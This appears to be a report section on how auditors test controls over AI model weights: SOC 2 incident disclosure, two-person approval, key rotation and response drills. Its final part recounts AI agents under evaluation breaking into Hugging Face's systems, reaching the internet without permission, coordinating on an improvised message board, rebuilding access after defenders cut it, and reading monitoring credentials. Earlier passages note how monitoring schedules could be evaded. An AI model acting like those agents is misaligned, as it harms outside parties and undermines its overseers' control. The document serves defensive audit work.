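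METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* covers only the design of its controls as of 1 August 2025, seven months before the theft. Its scope includes METR's production evaluation platform and excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. The stolen key belonged to METR, but the researcher's personal server was probably outside that scope, so the theft doesn't show that the report was wrong. The theft does suggest that an auditor should ask where copies of a credential are, as well as which systems the company has listed.

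The delay was longer at OpenAI. On 18 June, one of its agents opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, about six to eleven weeks later, after its latest SOC 2 period had ended on 30 June.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had committed breaches during evaluations dating back to April, so the earliest breach became public at least three months after it happened. This delay is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice the breach, because a company may investigate before it publishes.

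In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the companies' own AI systems got into other people's systems, which is a different problem from an outsider stealing weights. It is not public whether either company's SOC 2 examination covered the systems involved, so neither case is evidence that a SOC 2 report was wrong. But the delay in noticing the intrusions is relevant to weight access, because copying the weights could take little more than a day. If the hypothetical company takes up to ten weeks to notice an intrusion, an incident list printed on 30 June may be missing intrusions from the last ten of the twenty-six weeks it covers, or 38% of the period.

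### Disclosing significant incidents

A company must also disclose in its description of the system the nature, timing and extent of each significant incident it identified during the period, and how it dealt with the incident. The accounting firm Plante Moran explains in *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) that this requirement comes from DC 4, one of the AICPA's nine description criteria, and applies to periods ending after 15 December 2018.

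The threshold for disclosing an incident is fairly high. According to Plante Moran, the aim is to disclose incidents that arise from ineffective controls and lead to a significant failure to meet the company's commitments or system requirements. These would most likely be incidents that the company had to make public or report to a regulator, that led to sanctions, or that materially affected its operations or reputation.

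A theft of the hypothetical company's weights would almost certainly damage its reputation enough to count, though this is debatable if its commitments to customers concern only their data and the thief took none of it. The unapproved access granted during the server move probably would not count if the engineer never opened the weights. Customers would instead find it among the exceptions in the test tables.

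The theft of METR's key would be harder to classify. The credits were worth $600,000, but METR had not paid for them and believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. Reasonable companies could disagree about whether to disclose such an incident.

The auditor can review how the company judged the incidents it knows of, but companies with poor monitoring will tend to know of fewer incidents and so have less to disclose.

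### Discoveries after the period or after the report

According to Plante Moran, DC 4 covers incidents that the company identified during the period. If someone copied the hypothetical company's weights on 18 June, within the period, but the company discovered this in August, after the period ended, other rules would apply.

AT-C 205 covers both "subsequent events" and "subsequently discovered facts", according to the chapter headings O'Reilly lists. Canada's standard for similar work, quoted in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *8030 Subsequent Events*, requires the auditor to consider the effect of events up to the report's date. If facts emerge later that might have changed the report, the auditor must "respond appropriately".

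Older American standards, dating from before the end of 2016, took much the same approach. PCAOB's *AT Section 601 paragraph 50*, on examinations of compliance with specified requirements, said that the auditor should consider information about later events that comes to light before the report is issued. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, the auditor had no responsibility to keep informed of new events after the report's date, but might still learn of conditions that had existed at that date.

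Suppose the hypothetical company's auditor signs the report on 31 August, two months after the period ends, which is about as long as CBIZ took with minware. The treatment of an improper access would then depend on two dates.

| Improper access | Discovery | What the auditor would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| March | May | Report the failed access control, test the company's response and check disclosure under DC 4 |
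| March | July | Report the failed access control and reconsider whether the incident controls should have operated |
| March | October | Discuss with the company whether the report needs revision and who should be told |
| July | August | Consider whether the weakness already existed before 30 June |

The July discovery would complicate the entry "did not operate". The company responded to the incident only after the period ended, so there would still be no response to test. But if an employee had wrongly dismissed an alert about the incident in March, that would be a deviation in the control for evaluating security events.

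An auditor is more likely to learn about such events by waiting longer to sign and asking for updated records first. Asking in late August for an updated incident list, and for the alerts and outside reports since June, would have caught an event with the same dates as OpenAI's, but signing in the first week of July would have missed it. A quick report is therefore more likely to miss thefts, especially those late in the period, and customers cannot easily see this.

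The October discovery would be the most disruptive because customers would already have the report. For financial audits, Journal of Accountancy's *Responding to subsequent discovery of fact* advises the auditor to discuss the matter with management, determine whether the accounts need revision, and make sure outside users are notified. SuperfastCPA's *ISC CPA Exam*, a study guide for accountants, applies the idea to SOC reports, using the example of a breach that happened during the period but was discovered later.

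In a SOC 2 examination, the company might have to correct its description and its assertion about the controls, and help the auditor reconsider the opinion. It would also need to know who had received the report. Because SOC 2 reports are restricted to certain readers, the company should be able to list the recipients, and the auditor would again have to ask whether the list was complete.

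## Testing automated access controls and key rotation

The hypothetical company's software blocks privileged access to the weights until two people approve the request. If it blocked a request with only one approval in January, it should still block one in June unless someone changes it. One test of the software can therefore support a conclusion about all six months, if the auditor also has evidence that nothing relevant changed. Testing a manager's work once would not be enough, because a manager may skip a step on a busy day.

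### The argument for testing once

The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, tells auditors to expect an automated control to work consistently unless someone changes the application or the tables and files it uses. After seeing the control work, the auditor can look for evidence that it kept working, for instance by testing how the company manages software changes. Under a 2001 American standard described in the Journal of Accountancy, auditors could already test less because computer processing is consistent, but they were expected to consider checking that the control still worked.

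In public-company audits, the PCAOB allows a version of this called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline, then relies on that test in later years without repeating it. Each year the auditor must verify that the control has not changed and keep testing the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. The auditor should eventually set a new baseline, and when to do so depends partly on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

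It seems right to test controls over weights afresh in every period. AUASB lets auditors decide whether to rely on a previous year's test only if the control has not changed and does not address a significant risk, and even then it requires a new test at least every third year. These rules are for financial audits, but the same reasoning works within a SOC 2 period. If the auditor tests the two-approver rule on 30 June and can show that nothing relevant changed after 1 January, the test covers the six months.

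For weight access, the argument has three premises: the configuration stayed the same, only a few known people could change it, and nobody could reach the weights without going through it.

The configuration is easy to change briefly. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of branch protection rules, which stop programmers from changing important code without a review. An auditor working from a checklist may verify only that the rules are on, while a more careful auditor asks how the company would have noticed if someone had turned them off and on again. Suppose an administrator at the hypothetical company lowers the required number of approvals from two to one for three hours during an outage in March. Those three hours are 0.07% of the period, so a check at a random moment would almost certainly miss them, but a permission granted during them could last for months.

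The data that the software uses can also change while the software stays the same. The PCAOB points out that an automated interest calculation depends on its table of rates. The approval software likewise depends on a list of approvers. An administrator who added two accounts of their own to that list could approve their own request twice without changing the software.

A control can also stop working because something else in the business changes. The PCAOB describes a control designed for a file of positive amounts, which stops working when negative amounts appear. Similarly, a rule written for employees' accounts might not stop an automated account if the company later lets such accounts request the weights.

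Restrictions on administrators may be unreliable if other people can get administrators' credentials. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) describes an auditor who tests an automated control over purchases and the control that stops privileged users from altering it, and finds that both work. The auditor may still be unable to rely on either test, because nothing prevents unauthorised access to the database of usernames and passwords for people allowed to make changes. At the hypothetical company, a help-desk employee who can reset an administrator's password might also be able to change the approval rule.

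A way around the approval software is perhaps the hardest problem, because it may have existed all along and so not appear in a list of changes. The software governs only the requests that people send to it. A storage administrator might be able to copy a backup of the disk without sending a request, and the owner of the company's cloud account might be able to give an engineer permission directly. The auditor therefore has to find out who can reach the files and the keys by any means.

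### How often automated controls fail

Evidence that automated controls are more reliable than manual ones is weaker than it first appears. KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analysed more than 400 of KPMG UK's own reports on controls from 2021 to 2023. Manual controls accounted for 89% of the exceptions in tests of operating effectiveness and automated controls for 11%, but automated controls made up only 12% of all controls in 2021 and 15% in 2023. If they had failed as often as manual ones, they would have produced roughly 12–15% of the exceptions.

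The comparison may even make automated controls look more reliable than they are, because auditors often test an automated control once and a manual control many times, which gives them fewer chances to find a failure in the automated one. The reports also cover several standards besides SOC 2, and 60% were for financial services companies. The figures don't refute the argument for testing once, since a control that never changes should still behave the same way each time. But the fact that a control is automated is not enough reason to assume it worked.

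### Testing privileged weight access step by step

The hypothetical company's auditor could begin by reading the two-approver rule in the running system, because a policy document or a copy of the code may differ from the version in use. The auditor needs to know which files the rule covers, who can approve access, how long access lasts and whether the rule has exceptions for emergencies.

It also matters whether the software enforces anything. Insight Magazine, an accountants' publication, warns that a system's automated processing of a transaction may be just a process, not a control. For example, a script that gives an engineer access whenever a manager closes a ticket is a process, while the check that stops the script if an approval is missing is the control.

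Next, the auditor watches an employee request access with only one approval. The request can be for a harmless file, provided the same rule protects that file and the weights. The software should refuse. The employee then gets a second approval, and the software should grant access. Without this second step, the auditor couldn't rule out another cause for the refusal, such as a test account that can never receive access.

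One refusal tests only one way of breaking the rule. The software might respond differently if:

- the person requesting access is also one of the two approvers;
- one person approves from two accounts;
- an approver has left the company or moved to another job;
- the engineer adds more files to the request after the first approval;
- the request arrives through a programming interface instead of the usual web form.

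The auditor should try each kind of improper request that the design is supposed to prevent. "Testing once" therefore means testing each kind once, which in this example would take six requests. Repeating any of them 25 times would add little.

The auditor then reviews every change to the rule, the list of approvers and the emergency exceptions between 1 January and 30 June. Comparing only the settings at the start and end of the period would miss the three-hour change in March. For each change, the auditor checks who made and approved it, how long it lasted and whether anyone received access while it was in effect. If the company replaced its approval software in April, the auditor has to consider the old and new versions separately, as AUASB requires when substantially different controls operate at different times. If the old version is no longer running, the auditor will depend more on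 records from January to March.

Even if the company failed to control changes properly, the auditor may still be able to rely on the test of an automated control. In an example from the AUASB, a control against unauthorised changes did not work during the period, so the auditor reviewed the application's change log by hand to see whether anyone had made such a change. If nobody had, the automated control might still have worked throughout the period. This reasoning requires that the log is complete and that the people who could change the automated control could not edit the log.

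A list of everyone who could have changed the rule at any time during the period helps the auditor judge the risk that someone did. It should include people who have since lost the permission. If the company names three administrators, but five help-desk employees can reset their passwords and two executives own the cloud account, ten people could have changed the rule. The auditor can look for changes by all ten.

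Finally, the auditor examines all four approvals, matching each ticket with the other records and confirming that two different people approved it and that both were authorised on that day. If the software worked and nobody bypassed it, all four should pass. A failure would suggest a problem with an earlier step, for example that the auditor had missed a change or an alternative path.

### Whether the approvers judged well

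These steps can show that two people approved each request, but they do little to test whether the approvers should have agreed. The software would treat an approval the same way whether or not the approver had considered the request carefully.

AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which concerns engagements to report on controls, describes people as better suited than software to decisions that need judgement and discretion, such as those about unusual transactions. But people can more easily bypass, ignore or override a control, and they make simple mistakes. The document also lists the risks of collusion between employees and abuse by the person responsible for the control. Two-person approval makes abuse by one person harder, but it gives less protection if the approvers are friends or one manages the other.

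The auditor could use the AICPA's guidance on review controls, which, according to the accounting firm KSM, also suggests how much to test. The auditor could ask each approver what the engineer planned to do with the weights and whether the work was possible without a copy. The auditor could also check the timing of approvals, since an approver who agreed 20 seconds after receiving a long request at 11 p.m. probably did not read it.

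Requests that the approvers refused or narrowed are better evidence of their judgement than requests they approved. If they approved four requests and refused two, the auditor can compare their reasons and see whether they applied a consistent standard. If they approved every request in full, the auditor should be reluctant to conclude much about their judgement, even if the software worked perfectly, because there may have been no bad requests or the approvers may approve everything.

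### Querying the full log

A computer can test all 40,000 automated reads of the weights, so the auditor need not rely on a sample, which would almost certainly miss a single bad read. AUASB recognises computer-assisted testing of an entire population as an alternative to sampling. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, argues for such testing using examples of everyday failures, such as an urgent payment signed by one director instead of two. A query can find every such payment if the system records the signatures.

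For the automated reads, the auditor writes down what a legitimate read looks like, then searches for entries that differ. The table gives five possible rules.

| The query flags a read if | What it might find | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The account is not the serving system's | An engineer reading the weights from a personal account | A thief using the serving system's account |
| The machine is not on the approved list | A copy sent to an unknown machine | An intruder on an approved machine |
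| No machine was starting or loading a model at that time | A read with no operational reason | A theft during a genuine restart |
| The amount of data exceeds the size of the model | Several copies made in one operation | One complete copy |
| The model version is no longer in use | Somebody collecting old models | A theft of the current model |

Stricter rules miss fewer bad reads but flag more good ones. If 0.5% of the reads are harmless but look unusual, the auditor has 200 to investigate, which would take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Loosening the rules would reduce that number but might exclude a theft. Investigating only a sample of the 200 could also miss a theft, although it would be more likely to find one than a sample of the same size drawn from all the reads.

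Testing every entry removes sampling risk, but the query may be wrong. A misspelt machine name or a blank field can make a rule skip thousands of entries without producing an error. The auditor should check that the query processed all 40,000 reads and, ideally, add ten invented bad reads to a copy of the log to see whether the query finds them.

Missing data is a firmer limit. Large audit firms told the FRC that some companies could not supply data good enough for analytical tools. If the hypothetical company's log omits the machine name from 3,000 reads, the auditor can check only the other 37,000 against the rule about approved machines. Calling this a test of the full population would be misleading.

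A query can test only what the log records. If an intruder copied the weights from a serving machine's memory, the ordinary read that loaded them would still pass all five rules, because the account, machine, time, amount and version would be correct. Similarly, AUASB notes that access controls in ordinary business systems keep out unauthorised users but do not prevent an authorised user from altering data.

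Accountants often guard against misuse by authorised users by comparing records from different sources. In AUASB's example, a company pays for goods only if the purchase order, the vendor's shipping document and the invoice agree. The auditor could similarly compare reads of the weights with network records of the data leaving each machine. A machine that loaded the model and then sent out a similar volume of data would deserve attention, though a thief could avoid notice by spreading the transfer over several weeks.

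A query that finds nothing also doesn't show that the access rule works. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly, and does not let them infer that it is effective from the absence of errors in the accounts. If nobody tried to read the weights without permission, the log would look the same whether the company had a strong access rule or none. The 40,000 successful reads show that the rule allows access. The auditor also needs evidence that it refuses access, which must come from failed attempts to read the weights, either already in the log or arranged by the auditor.

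### What a key rotation changes

Key rotation can be automatic too, but the word covers several different operations. The hypothetical company uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another encrypts the first key. If W is the weights, d the data key and K the root key, the company stores two things:

- the encrypted weights, E(d, W);
- the encrypted, or "wrapped", data key, E(K, d).

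To load the model, a serving machine has the key-management system unwrap d with K, then uses d to decrypt the weights. The wrapped key is tiny compared with the weights, so replacing the root key is much less work than encrypting the weights again.

| Operation | Data key | Encrypted weights | What a thief with the old root key can still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new root key for future wrapping | Unchanged | Unchanged | The existing wrapped data key |
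| Rewrap the data key with the new root key | Unchanged | Unchanged | Any old copy of the wrapped data key, which still decrypts the current files |
| Create a new data key and re-encrypt the weights | New | New | Only old copies of the wrapped key and encrypted weights |

A log entry such as "root key rotated successfully" could describe any of these. According to Amazon's documentation, automatic rotation in its Key Management Service creates new key material and keeps the old material so that customers can still decrypt existing data. Rotation does not replace the data keys or re-encrypt the data, and Amazon warns that it will not reduce the harm from a compromised data key. If the hypothetical company uses this service, the weights it stored in January might still depend on the old root key in June, despite a successful rotation in March.

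Old keys can remain useful for a long time without breaking any rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) allows a key to be used for longer to read existing data than to protect new data. For a key that wraps other keys, NIST suggests using it to wrap new keys for no more than a day or a week if there are very many of them, and up to two years if there are few. The hypothetical company has few keys, so rotation every six months is well within that limit.

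An auditor should also check the rotation interval, which Amazon lets customers set anywhere from 90 to 2,560 days, with a default of about a year. A compliance tool that only checks whether rotation is enabled would pass a root key that rotates once every seven years.

### Evidence that a rotation finished

For the company's one key rotation, the auditor can start with the key-management log, which should record when the new key came into use and who or what started the rotation. The log establishes that a new key exists, but the auditor needs evidence about three other matters to find out whether the company stopped depending on the old one.

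Every wrapped data key should have an entry showing which root key protects it. If the company has 12 data keys and rewrapped 11, one set of weights still needs the old root key. The auditor has to get the list of data keys from the storage systems as well as from the team that rotated the keys, because a key the team missed during the rotation may also be missing from its list.

The log should also show which systems used each root key after the change. The serving system reads the weights all day, so its move to the new key should appear in the log within hours. A backup system may need its key only when somebody restores a file. If the last restore was in November, a month without any use of the old key would not show that the backups had moved to the new one.

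Lastly, the auditor should check whether the company disabled the old key by asking someone to try using it. A failed attempt is stronger evidence than a status label on a screen. However, a serving machine that still needs the old root key may run normally after the company disables it, because the machine already holds the unwrapped data key in memory, and fail only when it restarts. The auditor could therefore ask for evidence that each kind of machine has restarted and loaded the weights since the key was disabled.

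Disabling a key is safer than deleting it immediately, because the company can re-enable it if a forgotten system stops working. Amazon's service imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deletion for the same reason. But with Amazon's automatic rotation, the company cannot disable the old version separately, because Amazon keeps it as part of the same key. If the company's policy is to disable old root keys after rotation, it would need to create a separate new key and move its systems to it.

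### Rotation after a compromise

An emergency rotation begins when staff suspect that somebody has stolen a key or gained permission to use it. Staff then have to take several steps that a scheduled rotation may never require.

| | Scheduled rotation | Rotation after a suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days or weeks | Perhaps hours |
| Old key | Can stay available while systems move over | The company may need to disable it before every system is ready |
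| Keys to replace | Known in advance | Every key the intruder may have reached |
| Weights | Often remain encrypted with the same data key | The company may need a new data key and must re-encrypt them |
| Permissions | Usually stay the same | Staff must remove any that the intruder could use |

Permissions are easy to overlook when testing key rotation. In Amazon's service, the root key stays inside protected hardware, so an intruder is more likely to steal a login that can use the key than the key itself. Automatic rotation leaves the key's identifier and permissions unchanged, so the stolen login would still work after a technically perfect rotation.

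A system that processes one gigabyte a second could re-encrypt a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, but finding every copy could take days. If the intruder has already decrypted the weights and taken them away, changing the keys will not make that copy unreadable.

NIST recommends preparing a compromise-recovery plan, including an inventory of keys, a method for replacing them and the names of people to notify. An auditor can inspect all of this even if no key has been compromised. The auditor can also check that someone on call at night has permission to disable the root key, and can do so without approval from a system that depends on that key.

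A successful scheduled rotation still provides some evidence about an emergency rotation, because it shows that staff can create a root key and that the serving system can use it. It would provide more if the company also re-encrypted the weights, disabled the old key within a day and restarted every machine. But it would not show whether staff could identify which keys an intruder had reached, or whether an executive would accept an outage to keep the intruder out.

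More scheduled rotations would not answer those questions. Ten without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, and that limit would apply only to scheduled rotations. The auditor should therefore give emergency rotation its own entry in the test tables, unlike minware's report, which gives a single result for both.

### Continuous monitoring and judgement

Software that monitors settings throughout the period can provide much of the evidence about automated controls. In the UK reports, KPMG found that system access controls made up 8% of all controls but accounted for 17% of the exceptions, largely because staff acted late or kept too little evidence. Only 35% of these controls were automated. Software that removes permissions on time and records each change could therefore prevent many ordinary failures.

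How well monitoring works depends on how it collects data. A tool that checks the approval rule once a day has a 12.5% chance of catching a three-hour change made at a random time. An hourly check would catch that change but would miss five out of six changes lasting ten minutes. Someone who knew the schedule could time a change to avoid either check. A tool that records every change as it happens doesn't have this gap, unless an administrator can turn off the recording. The auditor needs to know which kind of monitoring the company means by "continuous".

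Monitoring also covers only the systems the company connects to it. KPMG gives the example of a tool that reports encryption as enabled for every database it monitors. Someone still has to establish that the tool monitors all the relevant databases and that staff correct any problems. A perfect result for the main storage servers would not cover a copy of the weights kept elsewhere.

KPMG also warns customers about what it calls the "Test of One" fallacy. In its example, an auditor inspects a single security alert, which shows that the company has a monitoring tool and that the tool produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with alerts consistently over the period. This is compatible with the argument for testing an automated control once, because the tool may generate alerts the same way every time even if people respond to them inconsistently. An auditor who tests one alert about unusual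 weight access should therefore treat the alert and the response as separate controls and examine more responses.

Large audit firms disagree about how far data analysis will replace sampling. One told the FRC that it could imagine using sampling only as a last resort, when neither controls nor analytical tools provide suitable evidence. Others still relied mainly on samples and had trouble recruiting people with the right skills. Firms that gave a figure credited data analysis with 20% to 60% confidence, depending on how sophisticated it was, so they still needed other evidence. The firms were mainly discussing how to check transactions in accounts, and they expected to continue sampling in tests of controls.

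Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms performing SOC 2 examinations rely too heavily on compliance platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. KPMG similarly advises auditors to treat a tool's data as a starting point. KPMG has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells that judgement, and its white paper gives examples but no data on how often automated testing goes wrong. The concern is still valid for access to model weights, because the most important decisions involve matters that a tool has no field to record.

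A dashboard for the hypothetical company might show four requests, eight approvals and 100% compliance. It would still show 100% if one engineer had asked for a complete copy of the weights to fix a problem that needed only a log file. To catch this, an auditor would have to read the request, understand the problem and ask the approvers why they agreed.

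## Evidence from exercises, simulated attacks and real incidents

The hypothetical company declared no incidents in six months, so its auditor has no response to examine. The company can still stage an incident and record what its staff do. A staged incident may be a two-hour conversation or a break-in by hired specialists, and the auditor generally learns more when the exercise is closer to a real attack.

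### Four kinds of exercise

A company can time several stages of an intrusion and its response: the intruder gets in, the company notices, an employee reaches somebody with authority to act, staff withdraw the intruder's access, and they replace the keys. Exercises differ mainly in how many of these stages actually happen.

| Exercise | What staff do | What the company can time | What it takes for granted |
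|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through an invented incident | Almost nothing | Somebody noticed, the tools work, and people would do what they say |
| Announced drill | Carry out the steps at an agreed time | Revoking access, rotating keys | Somebody noticed, and the right people are available |
| Unannounced drill | React to a staged alert without warning | Escalating, revoking, rotating | A real intrusion would raise such an alert |
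| Simulated attack | React, or fail to react, to a hired team | Detection as well as the later stages | Real attackers would behave like the hired team |

A tabletop exercise tests decisions but not whether staff can carry them out. An executive can say that the root key has been disabled without anyone finding out whether the person on call has permission to disable it. But the discussion may reveal, for example, that two managers each believe the other can take the service offline on a Sunday. It may also be the only practical way to rehearse a decision that would cost the company a day's revenue.

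An announced drill tests the tools by having staff revoke a real account or replace a real key while somebody times them. Staff know the date, so they may have checked their permissions and reread the instructions beforehand. The recorded time is therefore close to the fastest the company can manage.

An unannounced drill also shows the company how long an alert goes unread and how long the responder takes to find someone who can decide what to do. A few people must know about the drill so they can stop it if staff are about to alarm customers or shut down something important.

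In a simulated attack, a hired team tries to reach a target, such as a decoy file the size of the weights. The team records its own actions, so the company can work out how quickly it noticed each one. But the team has a contract and a deadline, so it probably won't bribe an employee or wait a year for the right moment.

A drill that begins with an alert doesn't test detection, which can be the longest stage of an incident. An organization could pass such a drill and still take weeks to notice a real attack. METR took about three weeks to notice that someone was using its stolen key. Once staff traced the misuse to a researcher's personal server, they immediately revoked the researcher's access, copied the server for investigation and replaced every credential on it.

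### Simulated attacks on British financial firms

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a testing scheme that the Bank and two other UK financial regulators have used since 2014. Specialists identify the attackers that a bank, insurer or other important financial firm is likely to face, and testers imitate them on the firm's live systems. According to the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic*, these attackers included capable states, organised criminals and insiders.

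Several of the 2024 findings concern what happened after the testers got in. Some firms could not detect data leaving their systems, which is the most important failure for weight theft. Others detected the testers but could not contain them. The regulators also found a lack of communication channels during the response, which can let an intruder watch staff coordinate it. A tabletop exercise would probably not reveal these problems, because participants normally assume that someone has noticed the attack and that containment works.

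The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic can be a single step, such as obtaining a password, so the total isn't a count of break-ins. The regulators don't give the number of failed attempts or say how many firms had each weakness, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. They also don't publish response times.

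The 2025 findings give a reason to distrust self-assessment. Firms rated themselves above target in every area of threat intelligence, and the regulators took the scores as evidence of well-established processes for detecting threats. In the same round of assessments, testers exploited poorly tuned monitoring and weak detection of data theft. The ratings and the attacks measured somewhat different things, but an auditor who had seen only the ratings would have judged the firms too favourably.

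The regulators advise firms to check that staff have made the fixes and that the fixes work in operation. For the hypothetical company, a simulated attack in February would be most useful to the auditor if the testers tried the same route again in May.

CBEST covers large financial firms, which may have more to defend and more old systems than an AI company, but regulators have supervised these firms closely for years. An AI company that has never faced such a test has little reason to assume it would contain an intruder.

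### Whether an exercise counts as a response

*Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from the compliance software vendor Strike Graph, says that in a Type I examination a company can upload a text file stating that it has had no incidents. A Type II auditor also needs evidence of something staff did during the period, and an exercise may be the only such evidence the company has. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *SOC 2 Academy*, stresses testing the response plan under CC7.4, the criterion on responding to incidents.

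Holding an exercise clearly counts as operating a control that requires an annual exercise, but it is less clear whether it also counts as operating the control that requires a response to incidents.

There is a fair case for counting exercises and simulated attacks as evidence that a control operated. When the auditor tests the software that enforces two-person approval, an employee submits a staged request, and nobody objects that the request was not real. In an unannounced drill, responders believe the alert they receive and follow the procedure, so from their side the control has operated. If auditors did not count this evidence, a company that rehearsed its response every month would get the same result as one that had never opened its response plan.

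The objection to counting exercises as incident responses is that people, unlike software, may behave differently in an exercise than in a real incident. Criterion CC7.4 also concerns "identified security incidents", and a staged alert is not one. One of the AICPA's points of focus under the criterion is that the company periodically evaluates the design of its response activities, which suggests treating an exercise as evidence of design. The company also chooses the scenario, date and difficulty, so if every exercise counted, it could hold ten easy ones in a period with no incidents and report ten successful responses.

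The wording of the control settles much of this. The table assumes a year with one successful exercise and no incidents.

| Wording of the control | Suitable exercise | Accurate result |
|---|---|---|
| "We test our incident response every year" | Any kind | No exceptions noted |
| "On-call staff decide within 30 minutes whether a severe alert requires a shutdown" | Unannounced drill | Operated once, on a staged alert |
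| "We contain and remedy security incidents" | None | Did not operate |

The middle wording is the most useful for controls over model weights because a staged alert can trigger the entire control. The auditor should state in the test tables that the alert was staged, so that customers can decide how much to rely on the result.

Many organisations use the weaker wording, which lets a discussion count as a test. TAMU-CC's *IR-3 Incident Response Testing*, a university's security policy, requires a test of incident response at least once a year and names the tabletop exercise as the method, so a two-hour discussion can satisfy it. The policy follows a control from the US government's catalogue, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, that lets each organisation choose how often to test and what kind of test to use.

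Scoring can be even looser. *17.7* in the Controls Assessment Specification, a guide to measuring a widely used set of security controls, says exercises need to test communication channels, decisions and workflows. But a company earns a point on one of its measures if the company's documents include exercises, regardless of how staff performed. An auditor of weight protection should ask for the exercise results, including what went wrong and whether anyone fixed it.

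### The response to the Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Both companies had to respond to the intrusion, and at first neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that AI-assisted monitoring had helped the company detect an intrusion earlier that week. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, so alerts may previously have reached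 responders more slowly at weekends, but the company did not publish the time between the first alert and the first action.

OpenAI gave a more detailed timeline in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
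| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and told Hugging Face |
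| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |
| 23 July | By this date, staff had shut down the workloads using that family of models and locked down its weights |
| 29 July | Staff found and shut down another saved version of the model |

OpenAI's response time depends on which alert it is measured from. Responders began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July, and they identified the connection to Hugging Face the next day. Measured from the alert on 27 June, the response took more than three weeks. Even the shorter delay was long enough for serious harm. Less than three hours after the July alert, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

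The response on 5 July would probably have passed a drill. Staff investigated the alert, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. But less than two days later, agents were on the internet again by another route. The responders had misunderstood the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen one in May.

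The later steps are directly relevant to weights. OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. The version found on 29 July had been left out of the lockdown for six days.

### Changes and outside reviews

OpenAI has since set targets that an auditor could test. Its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity becomes apparent, and the most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued even though the activity was real.

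OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring of that kind of behaviour. An unannounced drill with a different scenario would be a fairer test. The company plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly, which could give rarely used controls many more chances to operate.

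Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance. Both relied on OpenAI's technical report, so they interpret the company's account rather than provide separate evidence.

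*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They examined how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. On either account, the period they reviewed ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act.

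OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that the security company CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. In a later report, it said that outside advisers had validated key findings and suggested improvements. But OpenAI's own account is still the only public source for the response times. A service auditor given only that account would ask for the alert records and the log of each shutdown.

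### What a drill would have missed

Hugging Face staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the logs contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Hardly anyone would write such a refusal into a drill, and if the drill used harmless invented logs, the commercial models would probably have analysed them without trouble.

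A real intruder also reacts to defenders, whereas in most drills a revoked account stays revoked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

The incident also tested cooperation between two companies that each held part of the evidence, which one company cannot rehearse alone. OpenAI made the connection partly because it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

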